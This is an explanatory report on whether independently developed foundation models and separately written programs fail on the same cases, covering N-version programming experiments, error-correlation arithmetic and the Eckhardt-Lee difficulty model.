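# Whether independently developed foundation models fail independently

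## What does it mean for two systems to fail independently?

Aircraft makers, railways and nuclear plants have long protected against error by using several systems in place of one. This works only to the extent that the systems fail on different cases. The same condition now matters for artificial intelligence. Suppose a government screens messages with a language model, finds that the model misses some messages it should catch, and replaces it with another company's model. How much the government gains depends on how many of those messages the new model also misses.

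Screening of this kind already happens. *The Party's AI* (2025), a report from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), describes how the Chinese Communist Party uses large language models to automate censorship and enhance surveillance. Global Voices' *China is rushing to develop its AI-powered censorship system* (2025) describes a leaked dataset of 133,000 items that pairs content with instructions for classifying and ranking it by sensitivity. A model following such instructions can pass a message it should have flagged, or flag a harmless one. Either is an error by the operator's standard, though the sender may well see it differently.

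In the government example, both errors are misjudgments rather than outages. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis et al., 2004) distinguishes halt failures, in which the service stops, from content failures, in which it delivers wrong information. It also distinguishes failures that come with a warning signal from those that don't. People usually notice when a model stops working, and almost any working substitute helps. But there is often no warning when a model runs normally and misjudges a message, and a substitute helps only if it judges that message correctly. From here on, this report deals with misjudgments.

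### Separate developers, separate errors

A foundation model is a large model that a developer trains on broad data and that people then adapt to many tasks. Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI uses a similar definition. Most of the foundation models discussed here are large language models. A model family is a group of models from one developer that share a lineage, such as Alibaba's Qwen models or those of the Chinese company DeepSeek. Switching from Qwen to DeepSeek changes the model family, whereas moving from an older Qwen model to a newer one does not.

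Two systems fail independently if knowing that one of them failed on a case does not change the probability that the other fails on it. This is the ordinary statistical definition, and Knight and Leveson (1986) used it to test separately written programs in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They also point out that independent systems sometimes fail on the same input by chance, and that a pair that never did so would not be independent. Shared errors are therefore evidence against independence only if there are more of them than chance would produce.

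A shared error, or coincident failure, occurs when two or more systems fail on the same case, whether or not they give the same wrong output. If the only possible verdicts are "flag" and "pass", two wrong systems necessarily agree. On a question with many possible answers, they may give different wrong answers. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, therefore measure how often both models are wrong separately from how often they choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. The distinction matters in practice because two different wrong answers give a reader who compares them a reason to look again.

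When systems fail together more often than chance predicts, the failures often have a common cause, such as an ambiguous specification or the same training text. *Review of Software Design Diversity* (Bishop, 1995) reports that in the early experiments on separately written programs, the specification was the major source of common faults, because it was incomplete or ambiguous and programmers filled the gaps with the same wrong guess. In the message-screening case, if the government's instructions do not specify whether sarcasm counts as incitement, and officials paste them into the new model, the ambiguity remains even though the supplier has changed.

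To establish that two systems fail independently, one has to run both on the same cases and compare their mistakes. Two companies that compete, employ different people and never exchange code have developed their models independently in the everyday sense, but that only describes how the teams worked, not how their models fail. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) describes how early practitioners took independence to mean mainly that the teams did not communicate while they worked, and assumed that statistical independence of failures would follow.

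Ghanem (2026) makes the same complaint about current verification standards in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*. The IEEE standard for independent verification calls for technical, managerial and financial independence from the developer. Two organizations can meet all three conditions and still license the same model, or train on the same public text, and so have the same blind spots. Experiments on software written by people rejected the assumption that separately developed programs fail independently, and models from different companies choose the same wrong answers more often than their individual error rates would predict.

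Ghanem adds that independence is a property of a pair of systems over a range of situations, never of one system alone. The same checker may be independent of one model and closely correlated with another. Two models might also err quite separately on spam but almost always together on political satire, so a result on one kind of material does not carry over to another. A vendor who advertises only "an independent model" has not said which systems it is independent of, or on what material.

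### How often both are wrong

The error correlation, written ρ, measures how strongly two systems' failures are related. Both systems are run on the same cases, and each system's answers are recorded as 1 if wrong and 0 if right. ρ is the Pearson correlation between the two records. A ρ of 0 means the systems fail independently, because two variables that take only the values 0 and 1 are independent if they are uncorrelated. A ρ of 1 means the systems fail on exactly the same cases.

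Call the two error rates p₁ and p₂. Under independence, both systems are wrong at the rate p₁·p₂. The covariance of the two records is the amount by which the real rate differs from that product, and a correlation is a covariance divided by the two standard deviations. The standard deviation of a record of ones and zeros is √(p(1−p)). Putting these together gives the identity that Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use for two models that judge the same claims:

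P(both wrong) = p₁·p₂ + ρ·√(p₁(1−p₁))·√(p₂(1−p₂))

It requires no modeling assumption and holds for any two systems on any set of cases, provided all the quantities come from that set.

The error rates also limit the overlap, whatever its cause. The two systems cannot both be wrong more often than the better one is wrong, so the joint rate never exceeds the smaller of p₁ and p₂. It is also never less than max(0, p₁+p₂−1), because two systems that err on 70% and 60% of cases must both err on at least 30%. For reasonably accurate systems, the lower limit is zero. A pair can reach zero if, for example, one model errs only by passing messages it should flag and the other errs only by flagging messages it should pass, since no message can make both wrong. Bishop reports faults of this sort in two programs for a nuclear reactor protection system, where one function failed only toward "1" and its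 counterpart only toward "0".

Now take the government's old model, A, with an error rate of 10%, and its replacement, B, with an error rate of 5%. Out of 10,000 messages A gets 1,000 wrong and B gets 500 wrong. How those errors overlap depends on the correlation:

| Error correlation | Both wrong | Only A wrong | Only B wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (independence) | 50 (0.5%) | 950 | 450 |
| 0.3 | 246 (about 2.5%) | 754 | 254 |
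| 0.69 (the maximum) | 500 (5%) | 500 | 0 |

Each system's accuracy is the same in every row, but the joint failure rate varies tenfold. The last row also shows why a reported correlation needs some care to interpret. Because A makes twice as many errors as B, the correlation cannot rise above 0.69 even when A repeats every one of B's mistakes. A correlation of 0.3 is therefore over two-fifths of the maximum here, though it would seem mild on a scale that runs to 1.

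Bishop expresses the dependence differently, as the actual joint failure rate divided by the rate that independence predicts, which is the product of the two error rates. For the middle row that ratio is about 5. For the same correlation, the ratio grows quickly as systems improve. Two systems that each err on 10% of cases, with a correlation of 0.3, fail together 3.7 times as often as independence predicts. If each errs on only 1%, they fail together about 31 times as often as predicted, although shared errors are rarer in absolute terms.

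Gorbett and colleagues note that a more diverse second system may also have a higher error rate, which can cancel the benefit of low correlation. By the identity, a model whose errors were independent of A's, but which was wrong on a quarter of all messages, would fail together with A about as often as B does at a correlation of 0.3.

### Replacing, checking and voting

Whether the correlation hurts, and how, depends on what the second system is for.

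If the government replaces A with B, total errors fall from 1,000 to 500 in every row of the table, because the correlation affects only which messages B gets wrong. On the messages that A got wrong, B's error rate is 5% under independence, nearly 25% at a correlation of 0.3, and 50% at the maximum. Those messages prompted the change, so a government that expects B to match its advertised error rate on them will be disappointed if the models' errors are positively correlated. Officials who test B only on A's known misses will see it correct 754 of them at a correlation of 0.3, but will not see the 254 new errors it makes on other messages. If the two models have the same error rate, replacement does not improve accuracy. It moves most of the errors to other messages if the models fail independently, and none of them if their errors overlap fully.

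Engineers also have a fast form of replacement, which Littlewood and colleagues describe. One version of a program runs, and if a test detects that its result is unacceptable, a different version tries the same input. Correlation between the versions' failures has its full harmful effect here, because the second version runs only on inputs where the first has failed.

A government might instead keep A and use B to check it, sending every disagreement to a human reviewer. If the reviewer always decides correctly, the only errors that get through are those where both systems fail. There are 50 of these under independence and 246 at a correlation of 0.3. Ghanem likewise writes the rate at which flaws escape a checker as the product of the two failure rates plus a covariance, and argues that verification standards implicitly leave the covariance out. Gorbett and colleagues measure the value of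 the check as the share of the more accurate system's errors that disagreement exposes. In the example, that share is 90% under independence, about half at a correlation of 0.3, and zero at the maximum correlation. In that last case, B is right whenever the two disagree, so the government could switch A off without adding any errors.

As the correlation between the models' failures rises, the reviewer receives fewer disagreements: 1,400 under independence, 1,008 at a correlation of 0.3 and 500 at the maximum. Few disagreements can look like a sign that the models are doing well, but may only mean that they are wrong on the same cases.

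A majority vote needs at least three systems to settle every yes-or-no case. If each system errs independently on 10% of messages, the majority is wrong on 2.8%. If two such systems instead refer their disagreements to a person, both are wrong on only 1% of messages, but they disagree on 18%. Bishop makes the same comparison for safety equipment, where a pair that takes the safe action whenever its members disagree carries as little as a third of the risk of a trio that votes. The pair also stops more often, which is usually acceptable for a reactor but perhaps not for a busy message service.

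When errors are correlated, the error rate of a majority vote is harder to predict than that of one system checking another, because pairwise correlations do not determine how often all three systems fail together. Suppose each system errs on 10% of messages and each pair's errors have a correlation of 0.3, so any two systems are both wrong on 3.7% of messages. If the third system is also wrong on all of those messages, the majority errs on 3.7%. If the third is always right on them, each pair outvotes the remaining system on a different 3.7% of messages, and the majority errs on 11.1%, which is worse than using one system alone. Published averages of pairwise correlation do not show which case applies.

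The trio with the lower error rate is not better in every way. When the trio that errs on 11.1% of messages gets one wrong, one member still has the right answer, and a better rule for combining the verdicts might find it. When all three members are wrong, no weighting of their votes can produce the right answer. Groups of real language models seem to have many such cases. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) found that every model was wrong at once far more often than a standard statistical model predicted from the average pairwise correlation.

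## Did programs written separately by human programmers fail independently?

Engineers install spare hardware mainly because parts wear out, and two pumps seldom wear out at the same moment. A mistake in a program, by contrast, is there from the start and in every copy, so all the copies fail on the same input. A spare program therefore helps only if it is a different program. Even then, we cannot judge how well spare software will work from the success of spare hardware, as Eckhardt, Caglayan and colleagues (1991) point out in *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*.

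N-version programming was the main attempt to gain reliability from separately written programs. N teams each write a program from the same specification, and a computer runs all the versions on each input and takes the majority output. Research on it began in 1975 at the University of California, Los Angeles, where Algirdas Avižienis and Liming Chen published the first papers in 1977 and 1978.

If three versions each failed independently on one input in 1,000, a majority vote would fail on about three inputs in a million. Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, quote Avižienis suggesting in 1984 that developers might cut costs and raise reliability by combining versions they had not thoroughly checked. Someone also proposed buying the versions by mail order from hobbyists.

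Industry began using separately written programs before there was proof that they failed independently. The Airbus A310 airliner used two programs, on different microprocessors, to control the slats and flaps on its wings. If their outputs differed by more than a set amount, the system disconnected after a short delay and the crew used other procedures. Swedish State Railways ran two programs to control points and signals around Gothenburg, and the signals turned red if the programs disagreed. Both systems had a safe state to switch to, so they only had to detect an error, not identify which program had made it.

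Avižienis himself called it a "conjecture" that programming two versions separately would make similar errors unlikely. The early experiments could not settle whether he was right. Two of them could not even have detected an error that gave both versions the same wrong output, because the researchers counted an output as correct if the two versions agreed on it.

### The missile-launch experiment

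John Knight of the University of Virginia and Nancy Leveson of the University of California, Irvine, tested the assumption of independence statistically. Students in graduate and final-year classes wrote 27 programs from a single specification, nine at Virginia and 18 at Irvine. The problem came from an aerospace company. Each program reads simulated radar reflections, checks them against 15 conditions (for example, whether a set of points fits inside a circle of a given radius), and decides whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming missile.

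Knight and Leveson tried to rule out the less interesting causes of shared failure. They rewrote the specification to remove ambiguities that another institute had run into when it used the same problem in an earlier experiment. They told the students not to discuss the project, and answered questions only by email. They also gave everyone the same routine for comparing decimal numbers, because harmless rounding differences had looked like failures in the earlier experiment. But they let the students use any reference books, since two companies might well consult the same ones.

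Each finished program had to pass an acceptance test of 200 random cases. Each program got different cases, because a common test would have tended to remove the same faults from all of them. The 27 accepted programs then ran on one million random cases between May and September 1984. Knight and Leveson compared the results with those of a 28th program, which had already been through several million tests. A program failed on a case if it crashed or if any of its 241 outputs was wrong. This standard is strict, because only one output is the launch decision and the other 240 are intermediate results. Knight and Leveson estimated that a million such cases, all unusual radar events, would correspond to about twenty years of operation.

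Individually, the programs were very good. Six never failed, 23 of the 27 were right on more than 99.9% of cases, and the worst failed on just under 1%. Most did better than their own authors had guessed. However, two or more versions failed together on 1,255 cases:

| Versions failing on the same case | Number of cases |
|---|---|
| 2 | 551 |
| 3 | 343 |
| 4 | 242 |
| 5 | 73 |
| 6 | 32 |
| 7 | 12 |
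| 8 | 2 |

If the versions had failed independently, each at its own observed rate, there would have been about 127 such cases, a tenth of the actual number. Knight and Leveson's test statistic, the number of standard deviations between the actual and predicted counts, was 100.51. A value of 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence at the 99% level.

The factor of ten understates the overlap. If the versions had failed independently, three or more would be expected to fail together less than once in the million cases, but they did so 704 times. A case on which eight versions failed also adds only one to the total of 1,255, though it contains 28 pairs. Across all the cases there were 4,550 pairs of failing versions, compared with about 128 predicted under independence.

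The pair count matters more to anyone who wants to use the versions together. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2000), in *N-version design Versus one Good Version*, calculated from these data how often a majority vote would fail for every trio of versions. On average, the vote would fail 19 times less often than a single version. If the versions had failed independently at the same individual rates, it would fail about 640 times less often.

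The shared faults that Knight and Leveson had found by then all involved versions from both universities, so attending the same lectures does not explain them. Version 8, from Virginia, failed on 323 cases, and version 20, from Irvine, failed on every one of them. Less than one shared failure would be expected by chance. Other pairs came close to independence. Versions 6 and 22, also from different universities, failed together 15 times, compared with 11 expected by chance. A customer choosing two of these programs would have had no way of knowing whether they failed together often or almost independently.

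### Which mistakes the programmers shared

In one shared fault, four programmers compared the cosines of angles where the specification required them to compare the angles themselves. The two comparisons are equivalent in exact arithmetic, but a computer keeps only a limited number of digits. Near 0 and 180 degrees, the cosine changes so slowly that two different angles can have cosines that look equal. The fault caused between 71 and 206 failures in each affected version, but it made more than one version fail on the same case only eight times. Programmers can therefore make the same mistake without their programs often failing together.

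Another fault did produce overlapping failures. The programs had to decide whether three points lie on a straight line, which can be done by checking whether the angle at one of the points is 0 or 180 degrees. More than one programmer forgot the 180-degree case. One of their programs failed 231 times and another only 37 times, because the rest of their code differed, but the first program also failed in all 37 of those cases.

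Knight and Leveson attributed the cosine fault to a poor grasp of numerical analysis and the missing case to a poor grasp of geometry, rather than blaming the specification for either. About half of the 45 faults they found involved two or more programs. The others included ordinary slips, some of which caused more failures than the shared faults. One programmer, for example, typed the wrong array index, and that version failed 1,297 times. A majority vote corrects a slip like this whenever the other two versions are right, which is why the trios improved reliability at all.

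Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990), in *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment*, later went through the faults in detail. In some cases the programmers had made equivalent logical errors, which suggests that parts of the problem were simply harder than others. In other cases the errors looked unrelated, and sometimes sat in quite different parts of the programs, but still caused failures on the same inputs. Brilliant and colleagues concluded that some special inputs cause trouble at several points in the solution, so that programmers can go wrong on them in different ways. They thought that minor changes in how the teams worked would do little to reduce correlated failures. (There is also a mathematical explanation for the overlap, which the next section takes up.)

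Shared weaknesses are therefore hard to find by reading code. If two teams make different mistakes that cause failures on the same inputs, comparing the mistakes will not reveal the overlap.

### The critics and the reply

Avižienis and several of his former students attacked the experiment for years. They said it measured a "casual programming process" by "classroom programmers", that the program was too small to allow much diversity, and that proper N-version programming required stricter development methods and more testing. Avižienis and a colleague contrasted the experiment with their own UCLA study, in which identical faults were rare.

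In their reply, Knight and Leveson point out that the critics' experiments also used students. Avižienis had stressed that his students were paid and worked over the summer, but it is hard to see why this would stop two people from making the same mistake. Professionals might behave differently, though it isn't obvious in which direction. Knight and Leveson suggest that students' errors may well be more random. In their own experiment, a program by a participant with more than ten years of professional experience shared failures with one by a student who had none.

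The objection about size is fair, but it applies to both experiments. The missile-launch programs averaged 554 lines and the UCLA program in the same language had 1,288, while even a medium-sized commercial program had at least 50,000. The UCLA specification was longer, at 64 pages against six. But Knight and Leveson argue that the extra pages reduced diversity because they specified which algorithms and data structures to use. If so, the UCLA teams had less freedom to vary their programs than the Virginia and Irvine students did.

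The missile-launch versions failed on 0.07% of test cases on average, compared with 27% for the 18 programs in an earlier UCLA experiment, although the UCLA test cases may have been deliberately hard. Knight and Leveson cite a study of eight other programs in which extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults behind correlated failures, so more testing might not have helped. They suggest this is because a tester may overlook the same special cases as the programmers.

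The two sides also counted different things. The UCLA team counted identical faults and found only one pair among the 82 faults they removed before accepting the programs. But Brilliant and colleagues found that different faults can also cause programs to fail on the same input, so a low count of identical faults does not establish independence. According to Knight and Leveson, the published UCLA papers contain no test of independence.

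The critic Mark Joseph, a former student of Avižienis, argued that an N-version system gives a wrong result only if the versions make *similar* errors, since otherwise the voter finds no majority. Knight and Leveson reply that a system that produces no output has also failed. That is true of a system that has to keep running, but Joseph's point has merit when a system can stop safely. On the Gothenburg railway, a disagreement between versions turned the signals red, so two different wrong answers were much safer than two identical ones.

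Avižienis also objected to the word "experiment" because it implied that others could repeat the procedure. Knight and Leveson had published their specification so that others could do so, and in *reliability via n version programming* (2026), Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the study with programs written by language models. Much earlier, a group that included one of the critics, John Kelly, collected the same kind of data from the 20 programs of a NASA experiment and also rejected independence. The developers in that experiment had used a method close to UCLA's, so it is hard to blame the original result on careless methods alone.

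The dispute left open how large the effect would be in other programs. Knight and Leveson had said from the start that their result held for one application. They had claimed only that N-version programming might be less reliable than theory predicted if the versions failed independently, not that it was useless.

### Reactors and flight control

In the Project on Diverse Software (PODS), experienced teams in England, Norway and Finland each wrote a simple protection system for a nuclear reactor. Bishop, who worked on the project, reports that testing the programs against each other revealed no design faults, only faults caused by gaps and ambiguities in the specification. The teams often filled the gaps differently, so five of the faults appeared in only one version, but two appeared in two versions. These programmers avoided the kind of geometrical mistake that the students made, but they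 still shared some errors because they worked from the same specification.

Specification faults are also more likely than other faults to survive testing. In a German experiment on reactor protection, they made up 12 of the 104 faults found, but 10 of the 18 that remained after acceptance testing.

A follow-up to PODS found a reason the missile-launch problem may exaggerate the dependence. Suppose a program raises an alarm if any one of several conditions is true. If it evaluates one condition wrongly, the error shows only when all the other conditions are false, because otherwise the alarm sounds anyway. Because of this effect, which Bishop calls error masking, two programs with unrelated faults in different conditions tend to fail visibly on the same inputs. The missile-launch specification has many conditions joined by "or", and he estimates that masking could raise the rate of joint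 failure there to ten or even a hundred times what independence predicts. He thinks the problem may be "something of a 'worst case'" for masking.

The NASA experiment suggests that masking is not the only reason separately written programs fail together. Twenty two-person teams at four American universities wrote software that calculates an aircraft's acceleration from eight sensors, some of which may have failed. The calculation is mostly arithmetic, which leaves little scope for masking, so the programs should have failed almost independently if masking were the only cause. By Bishop's account, the average trio failed only about four times less often than a single version, largely because several teams had misunderstood the specification or the problem in nearly the same way.

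The results varied a lot around the average. Littlewood and colleagues break them down by how many sensors had failed earlier and whether another was failing during the test. The last column below shows roughly the gain that independence would give if all versions failed equally often. Unequal failure rates would make the predicted gain larger.

| Sensors failed earlier | Another failing now | Failures per million, one version | Failures per million, average trio | Gain | Gain under independence (at least) |
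|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | no | 73 | 17 | 4.3 | 4,600 |
| 0 | yes | 472 | 140 | 3.4 | 710 |
| 1 | no | 38 | 18 | 2.1 | 8,800 |
| 1 | yes | 6,387 | 100 | 64 | 52 |
| 2 | no | 83 | 17 | 4.9 | 4,000 |
| 2 | yes | 28,928 | 2,400 | 12 | 12 |

In the four states where single versions were most reliable, a trio did only two to five times better than a single version. If the versions had failed independently, it would have done hundreds or thousands of times better. In the two states where single versions were least reliable, the gain was close to the minimum in the last column. This may be because many of the failures in those states came from individual versions. Cai, Lyu and Vouk note in *An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming* that one fault in one NASA version caused more than half of all the failures in the final tests. Voting easily corrects for a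 fault like that. Without such faults, the remaining failures are more likely to be shared, so voting helps less.

Estimates of the overall gain in the NASA experiment therefore differ widely. Bishop gives four, the failure rates in Knight and Leveson's reply imply about 30, and Cai and colleagues give a range of 80 to 330. That range looks too high because it is based on a single-version failure rate of 6.9%, more than twice the highest rate in the table.

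Better development reduced the number of shared faults. The UCLA group wrote a flight-control program in six languages, with strict rules for how the teams asked questions and how the coordinator sent out corrections. Bishop reports only two common faults among 93 that came from the specification. One came from illegible text, and the other from a team that had not acted on a correction. The University of Iowa and the aerospace company Rockwell then ran a similar experiment with improved rules and much heavier testing. The average trio of versions failed about 13 times less often than a single version, or about 58 times less often counting the voting system's ability to correct errors. Those figures are from after one round of acceptance testing. After another round, 11 of the 12 versions had no known faults, so voting could improve very little.

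The result most favorable to independence came from Hong Kong in 2002, where 34 teams of undergraduates wrote new versions of the NASA sensor program from a corrected specification. Cai and colleagues report that 30 of the versions passed all 100,000 final tests. The other four produced 57 coincident failures in total, close to the roughly 63 expected from their individual failure rates if they failed independently.

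This is the only experiment here in which assuming independence would have given roughly the right answer, partly because an excess of joint failures in one pair of versions happened to offset a shortfall in another. Versions 22 and 34 failed together 25 times, compared with the eight expected by chance. Version 29 failed only in exceptional sensor states and version 22 failed mostly in ordinary ones, so these two never failed together, although 17 joint failures would be expected by chance.

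Cai and colleagues claim that three versions were 900 to 20,000 times as reliable as one, but this is too high for a majority vote. Their calculation treats each coincident failure as if it defeated only one trio. But two wrong versions outvote the third in every trio that contains them both, and with 34 versions there are 32 such trios. Corrected for this, their raw counts give a gain of about 450 times, which is still far more than in any of the earlier experiments.

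### Are several versions worth the cost?

In all of these experiments, several versions did better on average than one, but usually by much less than if they had failed independently. Whether the improvement justifies paying for the extra versions depends on what else the money could buy.

Hatton (1997), in *N-version design versus one good version*, argued that several versions can be more reliable than one excellent program even if they don't fail independently. If the best development methods produce a program five times as reliable as an ordinary one, and three ordinary versions together are 19 times as reliable as one, as in the missile-launch data, then the three versions are nearly four times as reliable as the excellent program. Hatton concluded that running diverse versions in parallel was significantly better than using even the best single program, especially where failure has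 serious consequences.

Littlewood and colleagues doubt that this always holds. Hatton also expected the advantage of diversity to grow as programs improve. To check this, Littlewood and colleagues removed the worst missile-launch versions one at a time, roughly imitating a better development process. The gain from a trio first fell from 19 to 7, then rose unevenly to as much as 92. In the NASA data, by contrast, gains were smaller where the versions were more reliable. They acknowledge that neither experiment was designed to answer this question, but the disagreement is enough to show that a buyer cannot assume Hatton's ratio in advance.

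Three teams that share the budget for one may each produce a worse program. *N-Version Programming... For the nth Time* (2009) cites a 2001 analysis by Lui Sha, who concluded that it is almost always better to put a fixed amount of development effort into one program than to split it among three.

Bishop takes an intermediate view. He calculates that if each version has a 90% chance of having no faults, a trio is about three times less likely than a single program to expose its users to a fault. At 99% it is about thirty times less likely, and at 50% there is no difference. So diversity helps most when the programs are already good, and it cannot replace careful development. The calculation assumes that a fault in one version does not make a fault in another more likely. The same kind of assumption failed in the missile-launch experiment, and without it the advantage would be smaller.

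He also sees a benefit to having multiple versions even if they never vote in operation, because developers can run them against each other before release and investigate every disagreement. In a repeat of PODS, this exposed 31 of 33 distinct faults. It can't expose a fault that makes every version give the same wrong answer, but it is an inexpensive way to find the others.

None of this achieves the reliability that aircraft makers wanted from N-version programming. American aviation rules require that critical systems fail no more than about once in a billion hours, and Knight and Leveson wrote that nobody had shown the method could guarantee this. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment could justify assuming independence in that range. At that rate, a single test system would run for more than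 100,000 years on average before failing once.

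## Why would developers who never meet make the same mistakes?

Some inputs are harder to handle correctly than others, and this alone makes separately written programs fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent. Eckhardt and Lee proved this in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (1985), a year before Knight and Leveson published their experiment. The proof holds even if the developers never talk to each other or copy each other's work.

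Eckhardt and Lee illustrate the idea with coins. Suppose two coins each land tails 40% of the time under one set of conditions and 60% under another, and the two sets are equally likely. Each coin lands tails half the time overall. Neither coin affects the other, but both land tails on 26% of tosses, rather than the 25% expected if they were independent. If the chances were 10% and 90% instead, both would land tails on 41% of tosses.

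### The difficulty of an input

In the software version of this argument, the programs are the coins and the input is the set of conditions. Teams could write many different programs from a given specification, some more likely than others. The difficulty function, θ(x), is the probability that a program drawn at random from this population fails on input x. Littlewood and colleagues give an example with four possible programs, which a team would write with probabilities of 10%, 20%, 40% and 30%. If the first three fail on some input and the fourth does not, the difficulty of that input is 0.7.

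Two teams that work separately amount to two independent draws from the population. On a given input x, both versions fail with probability θ(x)², so for any single input their failures are independent. But nobody knows which input will come next. The overall rate of joint failure is therefore the average of θ² over all inputs, weighted by how often each input occurs. The average of a square equals the square of the average plus the variance, so:

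P(both fail) = E[θ²] = E[θ]² + Var(θ)

E[θ] is the average difficulty, which is also the failure rate of an average version, so E[θ]² would be the joint failure rate if two versions failed independently. Var(θ), the variance of difficulty across inputs, is never negative, and it is zero only if all the inputs that occur in practice are equally hard. Eckhardt and Lee thought equal difficulty unlikely in most applications.

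Suppose 99% of inputs are ordinary, with a difficulty of 0.001, and 1% are hard, with a difficulty of 0.5. An average version fails on 0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.5, or about 0.6%, of inputs. If failures were independent, two versions would both fail on about 36 inputs in a million. They actually both fail on 0.99 × 0.001² + 0.01 × 0.5², or about 2,500 in a million, about 70 times as many. All but about one of those 2,500 are hard inputs.

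One version's failure is evidence that the input was hard. If the first version fails, the chance that the input is hard rises from 1% to 83%, and the chance that the second version also fails rises from 0.6% to 42%. Kim, Vouk and McAllister, in *A Practical Implementation of Maximum Likelihood Voting*, call this indirect dependence, because neither failure causes the other but both depend on how hard the input is.

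Hardware can behave in the same way. *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* (Littlewood, 1996) describes an emergency cooling system with two pumps. If one pump does not start, conditions are probably harsh, so the other is also less likely to start. An engineer named Hughes had published a similar model for hardware in 1987, apparently without knowing of Eckhardt and Lee's.

Making programs more reliable does not make their failures independent. Eckhardt and Lee describe a hypothetical population of programs in which about 99% of inputs cause no failures, and even the hardest input causes only one program in ten to fail. The average program fails on two inputs in 10,000. If failures were independent, a majority vote of five programs would fail less than once in a billion inputs. Because some inputs are harder than others, it takes 17 programs to reach that rate.

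Extra versions may not help at all on the hardest inputs. In the example with 1% hard inputs, a majority of any odd number of versions is wrong on half of the hard inputs. The vote therefore fails on at least 0.5% of all inputs, however many versions take part, compared with 0.6% for a single version. If the difficulty of the hard inputs were 0.6, most programs would be wrong on them, and a larger vote would be more likely to produce the majority's wrong answer. Three versions would then do slightly better than one, but seven would do worse than one. Eckhardt and Lee prove that voting does better than a single version, on average, as long as no input causes more than half of the population to fail.

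### Where the hard inputs come from

Sometimes the task is harder in certain situations. Littlewood gives the example of flight-control software, which is harder to write for a landing in severe wind shear than for level flight in good weather. Developers who attended similar schools and use the same reference books may also have the same "mental blind spots", as Salako and Strigini point out in *When does 'Diversity' in Development Reduce Common Failures?* (2013). These blind spots make some inputs hard for every team, even if the teams are completely isolated from each other.

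Ghanem suggests, as a hypothesis to test, that a language model used to check code may for the same reason overlook the flaws that a model trained on similar text tends to write.

A faulty specification also creates hard inputs. If it requires the wrong output for some input, every team that follows it correctly will fail on that input, so the difficulty is close to 1. If it is ambiguous, the difficulty is roughly the share of teams that choose the wrong reading. When most teams choose the wrong reading, adding more teams to a vote makes the wrong result more likely.

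The tests may contain the same error. In a repeat of the PODS reactor study, researchers found a fault common to programs they had regarded as perfect, and traced it to an incorrect acceptance test. Bishop warns that relying too heavily on several versions may produce only "high conformity to the wrong specification". He reports that more formal notation left fewer gaps and ambiguities. Giving the teams different specifications might also help, but those specifications may not be quite equivalent.

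Error masking can make programs fail together even if their developers made unrelated mistakes, and it may have exaggerated the dependence in the missile-launch experiment. Bishop's group discovered it by switching individual faults in the PODS programs on and off and measuring how often each pair caused a joint failure. Some pairs caused joint failures more often than independence would predict, and by almost the same factor, although the faults involved different data and had different failure rates.

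Suppose that on 5% of inputs none of the conditions for an alarm is true. Two programs each have a fault that wrongly reports a condition as true on 10% of inputs, and the two faults are unrelated. A false report causes a failure only when there should be no alarm, so each program fails on 10% × 5%, or 0.5%, of inputs. Both fail on 10% × 10% × 5%, or 0.05%. If the programs failed independently, both would fail on only 0.5% × 0.5%, or 0.0025%, a twentieth as many.

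That factor of 20 is 1 divided by 5%. It doesn't depend on the error rates of the two faults, which explains the pattern Bishop's group found. It also fits Eckhardt and Lee's model, because the excess comes from variation in the visible difficulty, which is zero on 95% of inputs and 0.1 on the rest.

Masking can also occur outside alarms, whenever a program takes the larger of two numbers or chooses between two calculations. Bishop argues that it affects all programs to some extent. For example, if two models flag any message that breaks at least one of ten rules, they may misread different rules and still wrongly flag the same harmless messages. Comparing intermediate results, such as each model's verdict on each rule, would show that their mistakes are different.

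### Giving the teams different weaknesses

Keeping teams apart makes their programs independent draws from the population of possible programs. Eckhardt and Lee already assume this, and the programs in their model still fail together. To reduce joint failures further, a manager has to change which inputs each team finds hard.

Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to teams that deliberately use different development methods. They might use different algorithms, for example, or different ways of testing. Each method has its own difficulty function, θA or θB, and the rate of joint failure becomes:

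P(both fail) = E[θA]·E[θB] + Cov(θA, θB)

The covariance is positive if inputs that are hard for one method tend to be hard for the other. Unlike a variance, it can also be negative, in which case the versions fail together less often than independence predicts. If at least one of the methods never fails on each input, the versions never fail together.

If each method in the earlier example instead had its own hard 1% of inputs, with no overlap, each version would still fail on 0.6% of inputs. Both would fail on the same input with probability 0.98 × 0.001² + 0.02 × 0.5 × 0.001, or about 0.0011%, which is below the 0.0036% expected if they failed independently.

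This advantage disappears if the hard inputs overlap even slightly:

| Share of each method's hard inputs that are also hard for the other | Joint failures per million inputs |
|---|---|
| None | 11 |
| 1% | 36 (same as independence) |
| 10% | 260 |
| 50% | 1,256 |
| All | 2,501 |

Two versions built by methods that share only a tenth of their hard inputs still fail together seven times as often as they would if their failures were independent. But they fail together about a tenth as often as two versions built by the same method. Using different methods can therefore be well worthwhile even if the failures are far from independent.

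There is little evidence that real projects achieve negative covariance. Littlewood and Miller found a positive correlation in the missile-launch data and a negative one in data from an experiment where researchers deliberately inserted errors. Littlewood and colleagues call the second case "rather a contrived one" and see no way to justify assuming a negative correlation in a real application.

It is also hard to predict which differences will matter. Bishop reports that the choice of programming language had little effect on how many faults the versions shared, even though using different languages seems an obvious way to make programs differ. A programmer who has misunderstood the geometry will probably make the same mistake in any language.

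If two methods are equally reliable, using both is at least as good at preventing joint failures as using either one twice. With three equally good methods and five versions, Littlewood and Miller's results favor spreading the versions as evenly as possible, with two versions from each of two methods and one from the third, rather than three from one method and one from each of the others. These results apply to systems that fail only if every version fails. In a majority vote among three versions, using different methods can make the system less reliable if a different pair of versions is wrong each time.

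### How far to trust the models

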